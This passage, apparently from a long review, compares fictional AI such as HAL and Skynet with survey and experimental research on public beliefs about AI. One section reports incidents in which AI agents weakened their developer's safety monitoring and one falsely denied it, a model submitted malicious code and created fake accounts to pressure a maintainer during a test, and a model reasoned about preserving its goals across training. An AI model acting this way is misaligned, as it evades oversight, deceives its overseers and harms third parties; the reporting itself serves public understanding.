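| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

HAL counts as a "buddy" because it does a particular job alongside people and has the shape of a tool, in this case a spaceship. Skynet belongs with the machines that run networks and buildings, a type that appears in the sample only from 1970 onwards. Skynet is unusual for this type, which has an average friendliness of 0.82. The average for all 115 machines is about 0.73, so most of them are fairly friendly to people.

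In the table, the three types that talk well are also conscious, and the type that can barely talk isn't. Someone who had read all these books could easily conclude that a machine that talks must have a mind, whether it is good or evil. Osawa and colleagues don't make this claim about readers, but such a belief could affect how people see a chatbot.

The high friendliness score calls for some caution because the experts looked for unusual machines and, when several were alike, kept only the original. A hundred imitations of the Terminator would count once. Noessel's list has the opposite bias, because he counted every *Terminator* film separately. Osawa and colleagues warn that their results may also reflect a Japanese background.

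### The Terminator and the robot cat

That warning matters for the familiar contrast between a West that fears intelligent machines and a Japan that befriends them. According to the Royal Society's report, people in the UK most often use the T-800 to portray intelligent machines, while people in Japan use Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. This claim appears in a box of ideas for future research, with no count for either country. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a Royal Society press release, stretched the claim by asking why Western stories "predominantly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator".

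Noessel's figures don't support that. US companies helped make 103 of his 120 titles, yet the most common message in the list is that AI will be a useful servant. R2-D2, WALL-E and the Iron Giant are all American. The report may well be right that British editors like to put the Terminator next to articles about AI, but that is the newspapers' choice, since films contain many other machines they could use.

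The claim that Japanese fiction favors friendly machines is harder to check. Osawa and colleagues scored machines for friendliness in 55 Japanese and 52 American works, so their data could settle part of the question, but they give averages by type of machine, not by country. Counterexamples are easy to find. In the Japanese animated film *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* (2015), a corrupt government uses an AI crime-suppression system that spares its own members. Japan may still have a larger share of friendly machines than the West, but no one has published the count by country that could show it, and Doraemon and the T-800 are only two examples.

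### What a count of stories can't show

None of these studies measures who watched what. Noessel gives *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which ran for seven seasons, the same weight as one *Avengers* film, although he points out that audiences have spent far more time with Data than with the villain Ultron. An obscure film also counts as much as a blockbuster. A better count would weight each story by its audience, but would still miss the people who know the Terminator only from jokes and posters.

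Films also don't necessarily show what their audiences believe. Saffari and colleagues write that the large number of metal robots reveals what audiences expect robots to look like, but it might instead reflect what designers enjoy drawing. They are more careful when they predict that the public has come to expect fully human-like interaction from robots, because they add that somebody would have to check this with questionnaires. Viewers can also watch a film about a robot and come away thinking about slavery or bureaucracy, as Hermann's readings suggest.

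The counts are old, too, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for the films and series of 2023 to 2026. Two newer works discuss stories without counting them. In *Visions of AI in Popular Culture*, students at SWPS University in Poland interpret selected films and series, and in *Fiction meets fact*, Endres and Frieß compare modern science fiction with real robots and AI. The gap matters because the writers and viewers of the newest stories have probably used chatbots. Those stories may show AI quite differently from older ones, or they may still show the same kinds of robots.

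### Stories and experts' worries

A story about impossible machines can still be about a real problem. Noessel tried to measure this by comparing his 35 messages with public statements about AI from research groups and companies. He reduced the statements to a list of demands, for example that people must be able to switch an AI off without retaliation. In his posts on the comparison, 22 of these demands had a match in at least one story and 27 had none, though the 27 later rose to 29 as he added material. The unmatched demands included that an AI should be able to explain its decisions, and that anyone affected by a decision should have the right to object and ask for a human review. Reliability was also unmatched, because the AIs on screen are all reliable and so it never comes up as a problem.

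Noessel then ranked the titles. Each gained a point for every message that matched a demand and lost five for every message he considered a distracting myth, and he multiplied the total by the title's score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The series *Person of Interest* came first, *2001* fourth and *The Terminator* eighth. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much reviewers liked each title, and the matches are one man's judgement. Even so, *2001* and *The Terminator*, two of the films that critics of the shared name "AI" mention most often, were among the ten closest to experts' worries. HAL and Skynet are dangerous because nobody can correct them or easily switch them off, which is what experts wanted to prevent.

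### Seven traits, compared with the systems of late 2026

*Fluent talk.* Nearly all the humanoid robots that Saffari and colleagues studied could converse like people, which clearly set them apart from real machines in 2021. Chatbots have since closed most of that gap and can now discuss almost any subject in ordinary language. The remaining difference, which Noessel noticed, is that a film computer is nearly always right when it states a fact, unless it is lying, while a chatbot sometimes makes one up in the same confident tone. Films may not be why some people trust chatbots too much, though, because people are also used to pocket calculators, which are nearly always right.

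*Broad ability.* Noessel found that screenwriters strongly prefer AI with human-like general abilities, which he considered a long way off. The Royal Society's report said that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it is possible at all. Eight years later, the same general-purpose models write software, translate and do research. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins, which is usually done with specialised programs. So a filmgoer who thinks one machine can do many kinds of mental work is right.

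Whether this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a separate dispute. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, urged researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI. They criticized a study that had gone viral because it seemed to find a map of the world inside a language model, whose internal numbers could be used to predict where places were. Altmeyer and colleagues fed noisy coordinates mixed with random data into a small, untrained neural network and recovered a rough map from its internal numbers too. Such a map is therefore poor evidence of understanding, but their argument concerns what researchers find inside a model, and a proof of an open problem is an achievement whatever the numbers inside look like. They also dismissed an earlier geometry program because computers had been proving theorems in Euclidean geometry since the 1950s. That objection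 does not apply to the proof of a conjecture that had been open for 35 years. The remaining dispute is mostly about the definition of AGI, which Altmeyer and colleagues themselves call neither clear-cut nor consistent.

*Acting alone.* Film machines rarely wait for someone to type the next command. Chatbots differed from them because they did nothing between messages. Agents have narrowed this difference, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But a person usually sets an agent's task, while many fictional AIs choose their own. HAL is closer to an agent in this respect than Skynet in the Terminator films is, because people gave HAL its mission.

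The belief that AI works against its instructions is the one people have most often attributed to films, and there is now evidence from real systems. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

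The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reports that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the attacks were no less frequent. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement harder to judge. The institute had left internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off, so the case doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would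 see similar behavior.

In both cases, the agents were carrying out tasks in ways that the people in charge hadn't wanted, which doesn't look much like a robot uprising. Noessel's list includes the message that AI will interpret instructions in surprising and threatening ways, but it ranks only 26th of 35 by frequency, while the message that AI wants to subjugate humanity ranks third. The fake accounts and the false denial fit his fourth most common message, that AI will deceive people. Films have made audiences familiar with machines that disobey and deceive, but usually from motives such as hatred or a wish for power, and neither case gives any reason to assume such a motive.

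The films are still misleading when they give AI a human body. The most capable AI systems are programs that run in data centres, and most people meet them as text or a voice. Humanoid robots exist, and Endres and Frieß discuss Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Tesla's Optimus, but when companies advertise an AI that writes reports, they mean a program. A person who pictures a robot may overlook an AI system without a body, such as one that screens job applications.

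*Feelings.* The scores from Osawa and colleagues show that most talking machines in fiction are conscious, and stories often let the audience know that the feelings are real. Users of real systems have no such confirmation. A chatbot can write that it is sad, but its training text contains countless sentences in which people write the same thing, so it could produce the words with or without a feeling behind them. Altmeyer and colleagues also note that people readily see human qualities in things that lack them. This is a reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot feels something, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot feels nothing, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Some films handle this uncertainty better than their reputation suggests. Much of *Ex Machina* (2014) is about a man who can't tell whether the robot Ava has feelings for him or is using him to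 escape.

HAL is a single, lasting individual with one memory, and when an astronaut disconnects it, HAL is gone. A language model is a set of numbers, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Each conversation starts from the same numbers, and a copy in one conversation has no access to what another is writing. Many products do remember their users, but typically by saving notes and adding them to the text that the model receives next time. When the company releases a new model, it may reuse the old model's name. "What does ChatGPT want?" is therefore a stranger question than "What does HAL want?", because it isn't obvious what "ChatGPT" refers to. *Her* comes closer than most films to how real systems work, since Samantha talks to thousands of people at the same time.

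There are, however, hints of something like concern for the future. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. This is far from a character with a life story, but it means that the absence of a single continuous memory doesn't rule out behaviour that carries over from one version to the next.

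### Which beliefs count as mistakes

A researcher needs a correct answer before calling a belief a misconception, and for AI the correct answers have changed quickly. *Untold AI* lists 12 messages that Noessel found in stories but not among experts' concerns, and he calls them "pure fiction". One is that AI will be evil. Another is that feelings or sentience will appear in a machine spontaneously, as in *Electric Dreams* (1984), where spilled champagne makes a computer sentient. Noessel's correction, that AI will mostly be what people program it to be, has held up less well than some of the films. Nobody programs a language model's behaviour line by line, and OpenAI couldn't explain why its own agents had weakened its monitoring. He was right that spilled champagne won't give a machine feelings, but the idea that a machine might behave in ways its makers didn't build into it has turned out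 to be sound.

People also make the opposite mistake of underestimating AI. Noessel cites a list of myths from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, that includes the beliefs that machines can't have goals and that AI can't control humans. If anything, people who believe these myths have taken the films too lightly. Osawa and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI was not as intelligent as humans. This was a fair summary then, but a respondent who repeated it in 2026 would be wrong about mathematics and several other fields.

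| Belief found in many films | An earlier verdict | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can talk with people about almost anything | Far beyond most real robots (Saffari and colleagues) | Right for chatbots, except that film machines are more reliable |
| One machine can do many kinds of mental work | A long way off (*Untold AI*) | Right, though whether to call it AGI is disputed |
| A machine may deceive people or work against their instructions | Close to experts' concerns (*Untold AI*) | Partly right, without the hatred that films add |
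| AI usually has a human body | Overemphasised in stories (Royal Society) | Wrong |
| AI is evil by nature | Pure fiction (*Untold AI*) | Wrong |
| A machine can suddenly wake up with feelings | Pure fiction (*Untold AI*) | No evidence of a sudden awakening; whether any system has feelings is disputed |

The last column describes only the most capable systems. A program that sorts X-rays still can't chat, plan or deceive anyone, so a patient who suspects it of secret aims is as wrong in 2026 as she would have been in 2018. The same suspicion would be reasonable about an agent with access to her email. A question about "AI" in general covers both programs, so the same answer can be wrong about one and reasonable about the other. Studies of what the public believes AI is, such as *Scary Robots*, can therefore record answers more easily than they can mark them right or wrong. Answers are easier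 to judge when they come with a date and the name of a particular product.

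## Surveys of what people think AI is and what they watch

When researchers ask people what AI is, the answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

### What came to mind before ChatGPT

Cave and Dihal, with Kate Coughlan of the BBC, surveyed 1,078 people in the UK for *Scary Robots*. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and took the paper's title from one of the replies. Of the 622 people who answered, 42% gave a plausible definition, meaning that they described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25% (156 people) mentioned robots.

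Only 14 of the 622 respondents mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, two *The Terminator* and two *Star Trek*. The film named most often shares its title with what respondents had to describe, as the shared-name argument would predict, but six people are far too few to show anything. The low total makes it harder to believe that the public has HAL or Skynet in mind whenever it hears "AI", though films may still have had an influence, because people can pick up an idea from a film and forget where they got it.

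About 8% of the answers expressed anxiety rather than an explanation, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Later in the survey, after reading a definition of AI, 44% said they had heard that computers might become more powerful than people. More had heard that AI would make daily life easier (53%) or that people would rely on machines too much and lose their jobs and relationships to them (55%). Among people with less education and lower incomes, 39% had heard of machines becoming more powerful, compared with 47% of others. This surprised the researchers because tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator.

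Two American surveys from the spring of 2020 asked for shorter answers. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,936 adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,222 people to describe AI in one word.

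| Survey | What it asked for | Answers about robots | Answers about fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scary Robots* | A description for a friend | 25% | 2% |
| Brewer and colleagues | The first thing that comes to mind | 29% | 11% |
| Nader and colleagues | One word | 37% | At most 11%, in a category with other future technology |

The less room people had to answer, the more of them said "robot". The wording is a likely reason, but it may not be the only one, because the samples differ in other ways. "Robot" may be a handy association rather than a belief about what AI is, just as someone who has to sum up France in one word may say "Paris" without thinking that France is a city.

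Other answers in the one-word survey support this reading. When Nader and colleagues asked whether people tended to think of AI as having a body, only 16% said yes, while 19% said no and 51% said it depended on the context. Most respondents (77%) knew that digital assistants use AI, so some of the 37% who said "robot" must have known this too. Respondents were less sure about software that works in the background, and only 47% counted recommendation systems as AI.

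Existing technology made up 20% of the one-word answers and future technology 11%, but the largest group said "robot" or "android". Nobody knows whether they were picturing a real robot, such as a vacuum cleaner, or a fictional one, such as C-3PO. The researchers' conclusion that people thought of existing technology, such as computers and personal assistants, rather than futuristic machines such as Skynet is therefore too strong.

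Brewer and colleagues counted mentions of particular fictional machines and stories among 1,936 people. The Terminator or Skynet came up 35 times, *I, Robot* or its star Will Smith 15 times, HAL, the favourite example of writers on this subject, ten times, and *Star Trek* five times. Another 56 people mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by machines without necessarily citing a story.

These answers were correlated with what people watched, which may have influenced them. Each step up in how often someone watched science fiction was associated with about one-third higher odds of mentioning a fictional machine. People who followed technology news had lower odds of mentioning one. This is some evidence that stories supply part of what people associate with AI, and that other sources can displace them. But people who mentioned a fictional machine were neither more nor less supportive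 of AI than everyone else, once the researchers had adjusted for other differences between them.

The widest of the early surveys covered 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019. Kelley, Yang and colleagues, who reported it in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), deliberately left AI undefined. In every country, people often described AI as computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. For example, a respondent in Nigeria wrote "Extremely calculative robot".

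The same 2019 survey asked where people had learned about AI in the past year. Films or television shows were a source for 40%, slightly behind social media (45%) and television reports (42%), but about three times the share who had learned from using products that contain AI (13%). This fits Kaiser's view that the public knows AI from stories, although most people who named films or shows also had other sources.

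Kelley and colleagues also asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and classed about 24% of the answers as "Futuristic". The share was 38% in South Korea, 34% in Brazil and 19% in the United States. These figures are a poor measure of how far each country sees AI through films, because the group includes people who simply wrote "advanced technology" as well as those who mentioned Skynet or aliens. South Koreans were also the most likely to call AI useful, and they often mentioned home automation and voice assistants, so they may have had household technology in mind when they described AI as futuristic.

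In a 2018 American pilot for this survey, the researchers used one version that defined AI and another that didn't, and people gave similar answers to the questions that followed. The one-sentence definition evidently either didn't replace what people already had in mind or told them nothing new. Both versions used the words "artificial intelligence", so the pilot can't show how a different name would have affected the answers.

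### Metaphors and definitions since ChatGPT

All these answers date from a time when few people had talked with a capable AI system. The best record of the period just after ChatGPT's release is a collection of metaphors described in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). In 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They used a program to filter out replies that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790 metaphors. Another program grouped the metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until they had 20.

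No single metaphor dominated. About 10% of the metaphors compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and another 10% to a brain. Search engines followed with 9%, assistants and robots with 8% each, and computers with 7%. Genies made up 4%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. The robot group includes direct references to the Terminator, but the study doesn't count these separately.

The figures for robots, 37% in 2020 and 8% in 2023, can't be compared directly because they come from different questions. The 2023 question asked for a metaphor, which invites people to name something that AI isn't, so someone who thinks AI is literally a robot has little reason to answer "robot". The trend within the metaphor study is more informative because its question stayed the same. Comparisons with robots, teachers, friends and assistants became more common over the period, while comparisons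 with computers and search engines became less common.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor was. They removed "AI" from sentences such as "AI is a teacher" and had a language model estimate how likely "he" or "she" was to fill the gap compared with "it". If the human words were more likely, the metaphor counted as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The metaphors' measured warmth rose by 41%, while their measured competence fell by 8%.

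The name "AI" and *The Terminator* both stayed the same over those 16 months, so a shift this quick more likely came from the products, or from what people read and heard about them. This favours the explanation that software makes people think of human-like machines because it talks. But the measure can overstate how human-like people think AI is. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because teachers are usually people, yet someone who writes it may mean only that ChatGPT explained fractions to her daughter.

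The metaphors people chose also correlated with how much they trusted AI, which is relevant to the claim that people's idea of AI affects how they treat it. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 types of metaphor added 3 percentage points, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added another 6. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. How often someone used AI was the best single predictor of trust. The survey had no questions about films, and its results don't show whether a flattering metaphor leads people to trust AI or whether people who already trust AI choose flattering metaphors.

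Americans who defined AI in their own words for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) gave a more technical picture. The researchers sorted the definitions into four groups. The largest, with 132 people, described AI as a predictive system that finds patterns in large amounts of information, which is much closer to how a language model works than to anything in *Star Wars*. Older people and those who knew more about AI preferred adjectives such as "artificial" and "fast", while younger people and those who knew less preferred "smart" and "intelligent". The younger and less knowledgeable people may have been repeating the name, in which case their answers came from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" rather than from films.

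Survey respondents may have something else in mind even when they are given a careful definition of AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which reports a two-wave survey, told people to think about systems that already exist. Its researchers still suspect that some of those who objected to AI making decisions may have been imagining an autonomous general intelligence. They recommend that future surveys give different definitions to different people, which would help test this.

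Before asking American adults any questions, *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) gave them short definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence" and also showed them pictures of chatbots and robots. This makes it more likely that everyone is talking about the same thing, but the survey can't show whether people picture a robot unprompted, since they have just seen one. None of these newer surveys repeats the 2020 questions, so they can't show whether fewer people would now say "robot".

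### How stories might change what viewers believe

If people get their idea of AI from stories, those who watch a lot of science fiction should think of it differently from those who watch little. Studies that look for such differences mostly rely on two theories from media research.

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring portrayals in the media shifts people's beliefs about the world towards those portrayals. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television as a whole, rather than whether one programme persuaded anyone. They thought that what people see night after night gradually comes to seem normal to them. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, such as local news or science fiction. The usual test is whether heavy viewers' answers are closer than light viewers' answers to what the screen shows.

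Cultivation theory depends on a recurring portrayal. In the counts of films and novels, fictional machines consistently talk well and usually have minds, but they are about as likely to be helpful as dangerous. The theory therefore predicts that heavy viewers will expect real machines to talk and to be conscious, but it makes no clear prediction about whether they will like AI. Most of the surveys ask whether people like or support a technology and never ask whether they think it is conscious, so they test the theory where its predictions are least clear.

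Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. An absorbed viewer is less likely to question what she sees, and may remember events in the story almost as if she had lived through them. On this theory, one gripping film could matter more than a hundred that someone only half watched. A third idea, perceived realism, is how true to life a viewer judges a portrayal to be. Someone who finds *Her* plausible and *The Terminator* silly might learn only from *Her*.

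For *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people how much science fiction had influenced their view of AI. Of these, 113 said at least a little, but only 16 said extremely. The researchers recruited participants on Reddit, partly in forums about science fiction and AI, and then among their own contacts, and 41 of the participants had doctorates. Even with a more representative sample, the answers would be unreliable, because people who have seen *The Terminator* are in a poor position to know what they would believe if they hadn't.

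### Fans of robot films like robots

A safer approach is to ask people separately what they watch and what they think, then compare the answers. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of twelve films with robots in them they had seen. The same people filled in a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Those who had seen more of the films tended to have less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.281, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

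This result doesn't fit the simple theory that frightening films make people frightened, since the list included *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Metropolis*. When the researchers looked at the films one by one, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* had a detectable link with attitudes. All three have likeable robots, and people who had seen them tended to have friendlier attitudes. None of the films with menacing machines had a detectable link in either direction. Riek and colleagues suggest that meeting robots on screen may work like meeting people from an unfamiliar group, whom people tend to like more after some contact.

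The researchers also raise a more mundane explanation, that people who already like robots choose films about robots. The sample makes this self-selection a serious worry. Of the 287 participants, 132 were at a London event for which they had bought tickets to an unnamed film and been told to dress up. They explored a warehouse full of actors and sets before the screening, and the film turned out to be *Blade Runner*. The people there who had seen the most robot films are unlikely to have disliked robots.

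The survey also recorded very little about how people had watched each film. Someone who had seen *WALL-E* once in 2008 gave the same answer as someone who watched it every year. Errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker than it is, so the nine films for which the researchers found no link may still have one.

### Support for AI, followed over six months

Brewer and colleagues used a better design, interviewing their American sample in March 2020 and 1,205 of the same people again in September and October. Both times they asked how far people supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). They could then see whether people who watched a lot of science fiction in March had changed their minds by the autumn. This makes reverse causation, in which attitudes lead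 to viewing, easier to rule out, but fans' attitudes might have been changing anyway.

Watching science fiction on its own predicted neither support in March nor any change afterwards. Following technology news predicted greater support in March and a more positive change afterwards. This fits the researchers' theory, because 55% of 114 news stories on AI from the same months presented it as a tool of progress, and 33% as something that could get out of control.

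Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. The researchers used their model to predict autumn support for different kinds of people:

| Habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Often watches it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Often follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Often talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

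Among people who kept up with technology news, fans were more supportive than others, but among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, fans were much less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that positive news coverage led fans to take the friendly machines more seriously than the hostile ones, and that frightening films make for better conversation. Both ideas are plausible, but the survey didn't record which films people had seen or what they talked about. The effects were also small. Adding all the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

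This survey found no overall link between watching science fiction and supporting AI. Watching more went with greater support only among people who also followed technology news, and with less support among those who talked about technology a lot. The lack of an overall link is roughly what one would expect if science fiction has about as many friendly machines, like C-3PO, as threatening ones, like the Terminator. Some later research nevertheless cites the survey as evidence that watching science fiction goes with support for AI.

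### Uploading minds and settling Mars

The link with support was clearer in a survey about technologies that don't exist yet. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered questions about mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing a planet so people can live on it). Support again ran from 0 to 4. Each step up in how often people watched science fiction went with about 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. Viewers were also slightly more likely to expect that people would develop terraforming, but not mind uploading.

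Stories about mind uploading do not generally promote it. In one episode of the series *Black Mirror*, two dead lovers reunite in a simulated world, but in another, a man keeps uploaded minds as prisoners and servants. The survey doesn't show which episodes people had seen. Still, its result is consistent with the idea that even an unpleasant story can make a technology look interesting and possible, and that this may influence people more than the story's warning.

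The survey also measured transportation, which is how mentally and emotionally immersed people felt when they watched science fiction. More immersed viewers were more supportive of terraforming, but not of mind uploading, and were more likely to expect both technologies. People who watched less than a few times a month received a zero for immersion, so the score partly measures how often people watch, and immersion is hard to separate from viewing frequency.

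Neither technology is called "AI", so these links can't depend on fictional and real AI sharing a name. The same is true of the film survey by Riek and colleagues, which asked about robots. If watching science fiction makes people warm to new technology in general, some of its effect on opinions about AI would remain even if AI were called something else.

But viewing and support could also have a common cause. *Conditional Values* (2026), which compares attitudes to AI across countries, finds that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicts those attitudes better than any other factor it considers. The link appears in most of the countries, though its strength varies. Someone with that belief will probably support AI and may well enjoy films about spaceships too, in which case viewing and support would be correlated even if no film had changed anyone's mind.

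This could also help explain why the two American surveys disagree. Brewer and colleagues controlled for how far people deferred to scientists and how much they relied on technology, and found no overall link with science fiction. The 2024 survey controlled for how closely people followed science news, which predicted support more strongly than watching science fiction did, but it had no comparable measure of deference to scientists. The surveys also covered different technologies in different years, so this is only one possible reason.

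### People who find the films realistic

The survey by Nader and colleagues comes closest to addressing whether people believe what they see. It began with focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers invited film students, computer science students and university staff to compare people who might make films about AI with people who might make AI. They showed the groups clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Her* and other films and games.

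The participants were more sceptical than they would be if films strongly shaped their beliefs. Only one thought that a doomsday caused by AI was realistic, and that person said it would look nothing like the films. In this person's scenario, a machine that was very intelligent in one way and very stupid in another would ruin the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Others worried more about bias, privacy and surveillance. Nobody believed that people could have the kind of relationship with an AI that *Her* portrays, though a few were interested in the idea.

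These groups were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers used them mainly to write questions for the survey of 1,222 people. That survey listed things AI might be able to do. About half the sample (624 people) ticked replacing human jobs, and the same number ticked solving problems by logic. Fewer ticked taking over the world (228, or 19%) or feeling emotion (87, or 7%), so by 2020 films had not convinced many Americans that machines have feelings.

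The researchers then compared people by where they got their information about AI. Those who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news, and by similar amounts. Many respondents named more than one source, so it is hard to isolate what entertainment contributed.

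Perceived realism gave more striking results. The survey asked whether entertainment media represent AI realistically, and the paper reports that people who agreed were "nearly 4 times more likely" to think they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI. The counts printed in the paper allow a check:

| Answer | Among people who find entertainment realistic | Among people who don't | Odds ratio |
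|---|---|---|---|
| I could feel affection for an AI | 153 of 361 (42%) | 23 of 149 (15%) | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 300 of 362 (83%) | 77 of 121 (64%) | 2.8 |
| AI can take over the world | 108 of 455 (24%) | 33 of 175 (19%) | 1.3 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 207 of 455 (45%) | 104 of 175 (59%) | 0.6 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 247 of 455 (54%) | 120 of 175 (69%) | 0.5 |

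The figure of 4 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who said yes divided by the number who said no. Among those who found entertainment realistic, 153 said yes and 208 said no, so the odds were 153/208, or about 0.74. In the other group they were 23/126, or about 0.18. The first figure is 4.0 times the second. But "4 times more likely" suggests that the percentage who said yes was four times as high, when it was only about 2.7 times as high (42% against 15%). The exaggeration is greater for optimism, where the odds ratio was 2.8 but the percentages were 83% and 64%.

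The difference in affection is still large, and chance can't easily explain it. For worry about an AI takeover, however, the paper reports a p-value of 0.005, which means that if the two groups didn't really differ, a gap at least this big would appear by chance in about one survey in 200. A standard chi-square test on the printed counts gives 1.73, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19, or nearly one survey in five. On these numbers, there is no good evidence that people who find the films realistic are more worried about a takeover.

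The mismatch may come from people the table leaves out. Its row on a takeover covers 630 of the 1,222 respondents, and the others presumably gave a middle answer on realism or none. Subtracting the printed counts from the survey's totals suggests that 87 of these 592 people (15%) thought a takeover possible. Including them as a third group in the test gives a p-value of about 0.001, which still doesn't match the printed figure. These people also ticked jobs and surveillance less often than either group in the table, so a test on all three groups might mostly show that people without a firm view on films also lack firm views on AI.

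In the remaining results, people who found entertainment realistic were more optimistic about AI, more open to affection for it, and less likely to think it would take jobs or watch people. This is odd if films spread fear. Nader and colleagues suggest that people who trust films learn about love and destruction, which films deal with, and neglect jobs and privacy, which the news deals with. If they are right, films did harm mainly by distracting people from surveillance.

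But "entertainment media" is a broad category, and respondents found some titles more realistic than others. The AI in *Black Mirror* seemed realistic to 57% of respondents and the AI in *Her* to 54%, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films and 33% for *Star Wars*. People who called entertainment media realistic may have been thinking of *Her*, which would explain the strong link with affection and the weak one with a takeover. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which could produce part of the link with affection even if films had no influence.

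The people who could imagine affection for an AI were not obviously mistaken, either, since the question was about their own feelings, not the machine's. People can grow fond of a car, and someone who says she could grow fond of a chatbot may be right.

Beliefs about AI could also influence judgements about films, the reverse of the possible influence the paper considers, because people judge a film's realism against what they already believe. A woman who has long thought that she could fall for a good enough machine will find *Her* convincing the first time she sees it. To distinguish her from someone the film persuaded, researchers have to assign people what to watch, as they do in experiments such as those on attitudes to autonomous weapons.

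## Experiments that show people a film or a story

An experiment can show whether *Her* persuaded viewers that they could fall for a machine or whether they already believed it. The researcher randomly assigns people to watch either *Her* or a film without intelligent machines. People who already like robots, anxious people and engineers are then equally likely to end up in either group. If the groups' later answers differ by more than chance would explain, the film caused the difference. The surveys couldn't show this because their respondents had chosen their own films.

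Even with random assignment, a group of 25 people can end up with a few more robot enthusiasts on one side. The result also applies only to the film the researcher showed, which may have little in common with other films about machines. Random assignment decides only who sees the film, so if the researcher correlates two of the viewers' answers with each other, that correlation is open to the same doubts as any in a survey.

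### Ninety minutes with a robot carer

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues started from the idea that stories make sense of technologies that would otherwise seem alien. They assigned 56 students, most of them women in their early twenties, to watch one of two feature films. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with the robot that looks after him, and 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction films from 2012 set in the near future, with similar lengths and the same IMDb rating. The students also found them equally absorbing, so narrative transportation can't explain any difference between the groups.

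The students answered three sets of questions on scales from 1 to 5, straight after the film and again about 16 days later. The questions covered how clear an idea they had of robots that care for old people, how well such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one themselves or get one for a relative.

*Robot & Frank* raised the clarity score by 1.00 point, and the difference was still 0.97 points two weeks later. This is a large effect, bigger than the typical spread of answers within each group. It is less surprising given that one question asked whether students could name several chores a robot could do for elderly people, which anyone who had just watched a robot look after Frank could do. The researchers didn't check whether the students' ideas about such robots were correct, so the film may have given them a clear but mistaken picture.

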